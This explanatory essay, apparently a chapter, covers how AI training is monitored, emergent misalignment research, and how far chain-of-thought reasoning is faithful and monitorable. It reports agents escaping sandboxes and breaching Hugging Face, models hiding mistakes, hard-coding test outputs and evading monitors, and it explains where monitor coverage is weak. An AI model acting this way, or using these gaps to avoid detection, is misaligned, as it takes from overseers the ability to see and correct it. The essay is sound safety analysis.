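Tests cover only the failures someone thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long-running tasks and gave to some of its staff. The staff encountered new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting staff use the model again. According to *How we measure alignment*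 (2026), OpenAI therefore uses fixed evaluations to measure known risks, alongside monitoring in training and deployment and adversarial audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

### Transcripts

During reinforcement learning, a model may use tools and work through a task in many steps. The transcript contains the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Transcripts are the richest of the training records, but there is far too much text for people to read.

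OpenAI therefore has other models read most of it first. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* describes four layers, each more expensive to run than the one before. Probes first scan the model's activations for worrying patterns. A reviewer model then reads the recent conversation, including the reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can read the entire history and run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs to determine whether to alert a person.

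OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible and accepts many false alarms, which make the later layers necessary. For example, if ten out of a million stretches of activity are real violations, a probe might catch all ten but also flag 1% of the harmless ones. It would then flag about 10,000 stretches, of which about 999 in every thousand would be harmless.

Missed violations are harder to notice than false alarms. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. A single missed violation has a 5% chance of being sampled. If there are k missed violations, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.95^k, which passes one half at k = 14. The sample therefore offers decent protection against repeated misbehaviour but little against rare violations, and the reviewer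 still has to recognise any violation it receives.

These transcripts help staff decide quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and must pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers.

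Transcripts of individual cases are poor evidence of how common a behaviour is. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports on cases that included models hiding mistakes from users and inserting instructions for future versions of themselves. It cautioned that the reports describe individual instances and don't indicate frequency, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. A transcript may also include the model's stated reason for an action, but that may not be the real reason.

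### A breach during training in September 2026

Monitoring helps only when it is turned on. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI admitted its monitors for such behaviour were not active in those evaluations.

OpenAI expanded the system. In September, an agent in a training run reached an outside service from an environment that should have had no internet access. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment.

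The records showed what the agent had done, when, and in which run. They also revealed the weak point in the network settings. That was enough for OpenAI to act, since fixing the weak point works regardless of why the agent used it.

The log of actions doesn't show why the model acted this way, because several causes could have produced the same log. Earlier rewards might have favoured persistence in general, or a few badly designed tasks might have taught the model that getting outside help is rewarded. The agent might also have found the opening by accident while trying something ordinary. These causes call for different changes to the training. A list of alerts also doesn't show how many similar attempts went unnoticed.

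OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through the new system, which sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had already studied, and no independent validation has been published. The September catch is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do, though it is only one case.

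### What a safety case asks of monitoring

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI says it now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

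The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the guidelines' specific requirements for monitoring. Developers should watch runs live with high recall, meaning they catch a large share of the real cases. A priority alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the affected run. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can trust them. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's reasoning, since training might otherwise teach the model to write reasoning that evades the monitors.

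Together these would support a claim such as "if the model tries to break out, someone will stop it before it does serious harm". The claim depends on the monitor's recall, the share of violations it catches, which developers can measure only on violations they know about. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming (in which testers try to defeat the system) as ways to check. These are sensible, but none measures recall on a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet imagined.

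Such a case also doesn't require anyone to explain the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies more heavily on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running models) during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that goes into everyday use needs a further argument.

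### When AI systems do the development work

The people described so far wrote the training code and chose the experiments themselves, but AI models are taking on more of this work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the percentages don't measure how closely anyone checked the work. At OpenAI, Pachocki attributes the recent fall in loss mostly to long-term research and computing, but he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

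*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) offers some evidence of what supervising such work involves, drawn from interviews with 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. Many found agent-written code hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

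Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and the study concerns professional software in general, not the training of AI models. Still, the shortcut would be risky in training. If an agent writes a faulty grader that passes its tests, the fault becomes part of the reward, and reinforcement learning will push the model towards exploiting it while the reward curve rises as it would in a sound run.

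Delegating work to an agent also changes what the people in charge know. An engineer who picks a learning rate knows why she picked it. If an agent picks it after a hundred trial runs, she has the logs and the agent's explanation, and must decide how far to trust both. People who monitor training at OpenAI already depend on models in a similar way, since they typically see an alert only after several models have judged it worth sending. More AI labour could allow records to be read far more thoroughly. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but doubts that progress there will be fast enough to let pretraining accelerate as much as it could.

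Monitoring can establish that something changed and when, but finding out why takes a theory, an experiment or a look inside the model, no matter how many people read the logs. Suppose the loss jumps at step 40,000. The log shows the step and the batch of text that came just before the jump. Engineers can use a theory of how much the loss normally fluctuates to judge whether the jump needs explaining. If it does, they can compare the model's activations before and after the jump, or reload the last good checkpoint and run the same steps again without that batch.

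## What changing the training teaches, and what it leaves unexplained

When developers find a problem through monitoring, they usually change the training and check whether the problem goes away. They can filter the data, fine-tune the model on better examples, train it on people's preferences, or change what reinforcement learning rewards. Each method can change behaviour substantially without showing how the model produces it.

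### How the usual changes act on a model

In filtering, people or a classifier remove some documents before training, so no update makes that text more probable. The model may still learn what the removed documents taught from those that remain. For example, if a filter removed every page about picking locks but left the pages that explain how locks work, the model might still learn how to pick one.

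Fine-tuning on examples of approved answers makes those answers more probable. Suppose the approved answer to a customer's request is "I can't share that account number". A model could give this answer because it has learned to protect private information, never to give out account numbers, or to refuse any request that mentions an account. The loss on this example falls in all three cases.

Learning from human preferences often requires a second network, called a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

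P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, there is a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. During reinforcement learning, the reward model then scores new answers in place of people. It is trained on which answer people chose but not on why they chose it, so a correct answer and one that only looks correct to a hurried reader can get the same score.

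In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the weights after each answer according to this rule:

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(answer)

A model might make eight attempts at a programming task, of which three pass the tests and earn a reward of 1 each. Two of those solve the problem, but in the third the model recognises the tests and prints the expected results. The average reward is 3/8, so the multiplier is +5/8 for all three passing attempts, including the cheat, and −3/8 for the other five.

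In all of these methods, the loss or reward depends on the weights only through the outputs they make probable. Any mechanism that produces the rewarded output therefore meets the objective, just as the two small networks passed the same test with different arithmetic. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it is more likely to find a mechanism that is easy to reach from the starting weights, though people rarely know in advance which one that will be.

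### Repairing a model after training

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI developers act like film-makers who leave a mistake on set for the editors to "fix in post". Developers train on huge datasets with limited curation, and when the model misbehaves, they ask how to fine-tune the behaviour away rather than why it developed.

One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model still had the same bias. Like OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins, the patch did not change the model's weights.

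Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the results can still be fragile. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which further fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and others in which people bypassed it by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. A model that refuses a request in the present tense but grants it in the past tense has presumably not learned the rule its developers intended.

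Nobody knows how to fix such problems by changing the training either. Suppose developers want an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies showing that matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and say that no current training method achieves the goal. OpenAI therefore had no proper fix for DALL-E 2 to use instead.

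Some safety researchers object that developers can't wait for deeper understanding when they are already deploying models. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term patches are often necessary, but they argue that developers learn little from a patch about the next failure, or about whether the same patch will work on a larger model.

They propose measuring progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

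- **Predict:** forecast a property of the model from its training setup, before the run finishes and ideally before it starts.
- **Intervene:** recognise during a run that it is heading somewhere bad, and redirect it.
- **Design:** choose the properties in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

Even the third doesn't guarantee understanding. A team could try enough configurations to find a procedure that works and still have no idea why it does. The Olmo team's search over four learning rates was a small step of this kind. Biderman and colleagues call a recipe that works for unknown reasons an "opaque success", and they want a theory of why training has the effects it does.

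The history of aviation suggests that people can get quite far without a full theory. The Wright brothers systematically measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and used the resulting tables to build their aircraft before the theory of aerodynamics was worked out. Controlled training experiments could play a similar role for AI.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The requests didn't ask for insecure code. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.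 Misalignment means harmful or deceptive behaviour that the developers did not intend.

For comparison, Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. These models did not show the same effect, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). The effect therefore depended on the context in which the insecure code appeared as well as on the code itself.

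The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misbehavior as 20% of answers to eight questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved in general, because the researchers had picked the eight questions.

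OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the effect and found that it wasn't specific to code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They generated correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers from any of these fields caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

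Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. This matters because another model, instructed to be wrong, had written the fine-tuning answers, and its style might have carried extra hints of malice. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than written answers. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

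Reward models are vulnerable too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned one on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer was marked as better. Its preference for harmful answers rose from 0% to between 86.0% and 97.3% in seven fields outside the training data. A developer who then used this model to score answers in reinforcement learning would reward harmful answers in all seven fields.

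Domingues and colleagues ran a much broader replication, with eight open models and 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and measured each change as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers has a shift of 0.5, or half of the possible increase. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers had shifts near zero.

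The original insecure code had surprisingly little effect. Across the eight models, the misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions was 0.00, although discriminatory answers became more common, with a shift of 0.18. Risky financial advice can have a much larger effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used it to raise the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from 0% to 40.7%.

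The ranking of the models is less certain than the effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be ordinary mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of most of its layers untouched, which may explain why the model barely changed. Researchers can now produce emergent misalignment in many models, but they still can't reliably predict how much a given dataset will cause in a new model.

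Filtering the data helps, but it is hard to know how strict the filter has to be. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, but with health advice it appeared when 25% was subtly wrong.

Repair is easy by the usual measure. Wang and colleagues found misalignment in only 0.1% of the GPT-4o model's answers after 35 further training steps on secure code, and in 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. However, the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the unrelated data may have suppressed the broad misalignment without removing the learned tendency to write insecure code. Domingues and colleagues also cite a study in which some repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt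 contained certain cues. Like the original training, repair selects for outputs, so it can leave the old mechanism in place in situations the repair data don't cover.

### Competing explanations for the spread

Training a model on bad car advice can make it recommend bank robbery. Wang and colleagues think this happens because models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from their pretraining text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad advice more probable and so lowers the loss, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

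Nadaf's experiment gives this account some support. Before any fine-tuning, he located activation patterns in a 14-billion-weight model that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one. When he removed these patterns throughout fine-tuning, 0% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention. Removing an equal number of random patterns changed nothing. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without the broader misalignment. Nadaf also didn't reproduce Betley's contrast. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

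*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. The paper compared a base model, its instruction-tuned version and a version trained on insecure code. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

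A third group rejects explanations based on characters altogether. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's activations on test questions were to its activations on the training prompts before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more "evil" answers to questions that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly opposite. Changing only the format of the data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as Python functions, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

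When Li and colleagues instead used prompts to make a model play an evil character, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to an evil persona. The result is evidence against a complete switch, but fine-tuning could also strengthen a character gradually, and more on questions that resemble the training data. Although distance predicts where the misalignment will show up, it doesn't explain why wrong answers about medicine lead to malice at all.

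The broad lesson may be easier to learn than the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* describes earlier work that found the broad solution more stable and lower in loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an exception by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They varied only the schedule, though, so a different kind of change might work.

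These explanations partly overlap, since a character the model already represents could also make the broad lesson easy to learn. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because supporters of each account have used different models, data and training setups.

### Finding a cause by experiment

The experiments identify a cause of the misalignment, although nobody has settled why it spreads. Wang and colleagues gave their models the same questions with either correct or incorrect answers, and trained three models on each version with different random seeds. A seed determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, so the answers were responsible, not the topic or fine-tuning itself.

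In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used the same logic to find out when a model learns a grammatical rule instead of a shortcut. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, whereas the shortcut moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

| Statement | Question by the shortcut | Question by the correct rule |
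|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The training questions were all like the first row, where both rules give the same result. The final test used only sentences like the second row, so a model would score 100% with the correct rule and 0% with the shortcut.

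Qin and colleagues kept those training questions fixed and varied a side task, in which the model copied statements. The first version of the training data had no statements to copy. The second had only right-branching statements, where extra clauses come at the end. The third had only centre-embedded statements, where a clause separates the subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does in the table. The researchers trained 50 models on each version, using the same settings and the same 50 seeds.

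All the models scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. On the final test, all fifty models that had seen no centre-embedded statements failed to learn the correct rule, while those trained with centre-embedded statements strongly favoured it. By the same formula as for test failures, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success without those statements is about 6%. Nothing else differed between the versions, so the copied statements must have caused the change.

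Results were less consistent when the training set contained both kinds of statement. Some runs settled on one rule and ended at 0% or 100%, while others switched back and forth between the rules from checkpoint to checkpoint. The training loss did not show these differences, because it was stable and similar across seeds.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated the task with 80 seeds and showed that a single run can be misleading. With 90% of the data favouring the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. A team that trained only one model could have concluded either that this training teaches the correct rule or that it doesn't. The average would also mislead. If 80% of runs scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, the mean would be 80%, a score that no run received. Results also depended on depth, with three-layer models trained on the same mix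 clustering around 70%.

Variety in the data also mattered. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five distinct sentence structures, models memorised those structures and couldn't extend the rule to new ones. Training was unstable with five to 20 structures and reliably produced the correct rule with 50 or more. In this small setting, researchers can therefore choose data that will lead to the rule they want, which is close to what Biderman and colleagues call design.

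Doing the same for a large language model would be much harder. Qin and colleagues used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words, and they warn that their findings may not apply to larger models. Repeating the 56-day run behind the first large Olmo reasoning model fifty times, one after another on the same hardware, would also take more than seven years. Short fine-tuning runs are easier to repeat, but even Domingues and colleagues did not have the resources to run several seeds for each of their 104 combinations.

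### Why a behaviour arose and how the model produces it

Qin and colleagues found out why training produced the correct rule in one group of models and not in another. Their linguistic explanation is that when clauses of varying length separate a subject from its verb, the last few words predict the verb poorly, and tracking the sentence's structure works better. But the experiment doesn't show how a trained network finds the main verb, which components are involved, or whether all the successful networks use the same method.

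A researcher might also trace every step by which a network picks out the main verb without learning that copied statements had led to this mechanism. Biderman and colleagues consider it more scientific to ask why a behaviour developed than how it works, because an explanation of the training process can apply to every model it produces. Such an explanation is more useful to a developer planning the next run. Someone deciding whether to release the current model also needs to know how it works, since its mechanism determines what it will do on untested inputs.

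A developer who asks which training examples caused a behaviour may want to know what would usually happen if the team shuffled the data and trained again, or how each example affected this particular model in the run that actually took place. The two questions can have different answers, partly because data that come late in training have more influence, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse them. Experiments with many seeds answer the first question. With Qin's mixed data, they show how often training leads to each rule, but not why one particular run ended with the shortcut.

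Researchers can trace emergent misalignment to wrong answers in the training data, but they are only beginning to identify the parts of the model involved. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the individual units of attention, called heads, in several separately fine-tuned models. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in every model. This suggests that the models share some of the mechanism, but the ranking doesn't explain what those heads compute.

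After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote in plain words in its reasoning that it was taking on another character, such as a "bad boy". This fits their explanation if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

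## Reading a model's own account of its reasoning

Most of the strongest language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. o3-mini's remarks about being a "bad boy" appeared in one. A chain of thought reads like an explanation, and anyone with the transcript can study it without access to the model's weights. How far people can trust it depends on how it relates to the computation that produces the answer.

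### Text that the model also uses

A chain of thought is output, so training can shape it as freely as it shapes an answer. But it is also input, because each new token depends on everything written so far. For a question x, the model draws its chain of thought c and then its answer y from these probabilities:

c from p(c | x), then y from p(y | x, c)

A model has access to the question both when it writes its reasoning and when it gives its answer. The question can therefore affect the answer through the written reasoning, or directly through activations that bypass the text. Suppose a model asked to multiply 47 by 36 writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then answers 1,692. It may have added the two written numbers, or it may have multiplied within its layers without using the written lines. The transcript looks the same in both cases, but editing it can distinguish them. Changing 282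 to 292 should change the answer to 1,702 in the first case and would change nothing in the second.

A model's written reasoning is output that people can read, but it may also carry part of the computation that produces the answer. How much it carries depends on the task. A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform has to pass through the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. The models' answers depended on the text much more on some tasks than on others.

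### Testing faithfulness with hints

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Nobody can compare the text with a complete account of the computation, so researchers usually plant a cause they already know about. They ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

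faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the rate at which models acknowledged them ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

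These rates also depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young cites a companion study in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but differences in classification are unlikely to explain the gap between 39.7% and 89.9%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do, so low rates don't mean that training models to reason made them mention cues less often.

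How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on what the hint does. In another study that Young reviews, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logical puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness rate can hide a difference that large.

The hints in these tests usually appear in the user's message, but an AI agent also gets information from emails, files and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model also receives a clue to the user's politics. The clue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appears either in the user's message or in a tool result.

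Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. A model can note that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side throughout without ever writing that it has decided to tailor the answer. They counted only reasoning that states the decision, and calculated

silent adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

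If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 open models in the study stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same words came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A separate task showed that the models could interpret the clues well enough, with each of the 11 tested identifying the preferred side more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user and tool by at most 7 points.

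Some of these answers would have matched the preference anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the clue, but a single answer without the clue can't show what the model would usually say. Their comparison between user and tool is more reliable than the absolute rates because the wording of the clue stays the same.

### What a missing mention means

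*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might make a model look harder for evidence in favour of C, and the evidence it writes down then leads it to answer C. The text doesn't mention the opinion, but it does contain the steps that produced the answer.

Researchers can test this by resampling, which *Thought Branches* (2025) uses to find where a hint takes effect. They cut off a chain of thought after a given sentence and have the model finish it many times. If 30% of the continuations end in answer C when the cut comes after the second sentence, and 80% do when it comes after the third, then the third sentence accounts for much of the shift toward C. Researchers can then check whether that sentence contains an obvious error that a model without the hint would have rejected. If the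 share instead rises by a few points per sentence, the hint has slightly biased the reasoning throughout, and no single sentence would look suspicious.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every missing mention as evidence that the text is mere decoration, but it is less reassuring for oversight. A supervisor who reads a sensible argument for C that doesn't mention the professor will think the model reached C independently, and she will be wrong about what it would have done if the professor had said B.

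### Measuring whether a monitor can use the text

For a supervisor, whether a model's account of its reasoning is accurate may matter less than whether it reveals misbehaviour. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader can predict the behaviour of interest from what a model writes and does. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can provide useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. If a model writes that it could pass the tests by hard-coding three outputs, a monitor should look closely at its code, regardless of how much that sentence influenced the code.

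OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measures this, using evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. In intervention tests, the monitor judges whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the model's answer. In process tests, it identifies which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem. In outcome tests, it judges whether the model's behaviour has a property that OpenAI can check separately, such as cheating on a programming task that has no honest solution. OpenAI repeats the tests with the monitor given only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

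The usual score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains as a simple product:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

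Intervention tests pose an extra problem, because nobody knows whether the hint made the difference in any single run. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times, gets round this by estimating a minimum share. Suppose a model passes a task 40% of the time without a hint and 80% with it. At least half of its passes with the hint must then be due to the hint. If the monitor attributes 30% of those passes to the hint, the score is

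0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

The maximum score is 1. A monitor that blamed the hint for every pass would also score 1, so the score needs a separate check for false alarms. It also doesn't show whether the monitor blamed the hint in the right runs.

All these scores depend on the monitor as well as the model. A better monitor may find evidence that a weaker one misses, so comparing two models is fair only if the same monitor reads the reasoning of both.

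### GPT-6 Astra

In mid-2025, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company concluded that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

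The system card reports that, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's reasoning scored lower than Sol's at most lengths, and so did its full transcripts. Most of the fall in the reasoning score came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more were empty or nearly so, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In three environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

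The length of the chain of thought doesn't explain everything. In one set of health questions, a planted opinion from the patient shifted Astra's answers overall, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The same pattern appeared in the hint tests, and here it persisted even in long chains of thought. A test of destructive actions also showed a lasting gap. On the impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take Astra's milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

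A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of the difference was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often cited the planted information. In other environments, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. OpenAI found that in one test, where both models were told to leak data covertly, Astra scored better only because it hid the leak less well.

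Astra probably writes less partly because it needs the text less. OpenAI found that Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. More of the computation can then go unwritten, which leaves the monitor less to read. OpenAI's adversarial tests also showed that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so tasks too hard to do without writing should remain easier to monitor.

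OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing alignment evaluations in which it respected security and safety restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. But less of Astra's activity is now visible to monitors, so the fall could partly reflect missed violations. Evidence that doesn't depend on reading the transcript avoids this problem. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs for Astra and 36 of 100 for Sol. Even so, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning often included remarks about being in an evaluation.

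### How training affects the text

Reinforcement learning changes the chain of thought even if the reward depends only on the answer. The update makes the whole successful attempt more probable, including its reasoning:

log p(c, y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | x, c)

Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning in a rewarded attempt more probable whether or not it gives an honest account, and models don't reliably disclose what influenced their answers. Young cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained this way to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

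Rewarding the text directly has a different drawback. If training penalises reasoning that mentions misbehaviour, a model can learn to keep misbehaving without writing about it, which would leave a monitor without its evidence. For this reason, OpenAI has a rule that automated graders should not see the reasoning. Other models can still read it to flag problems, as long as their verdicts aren't used as rewards.

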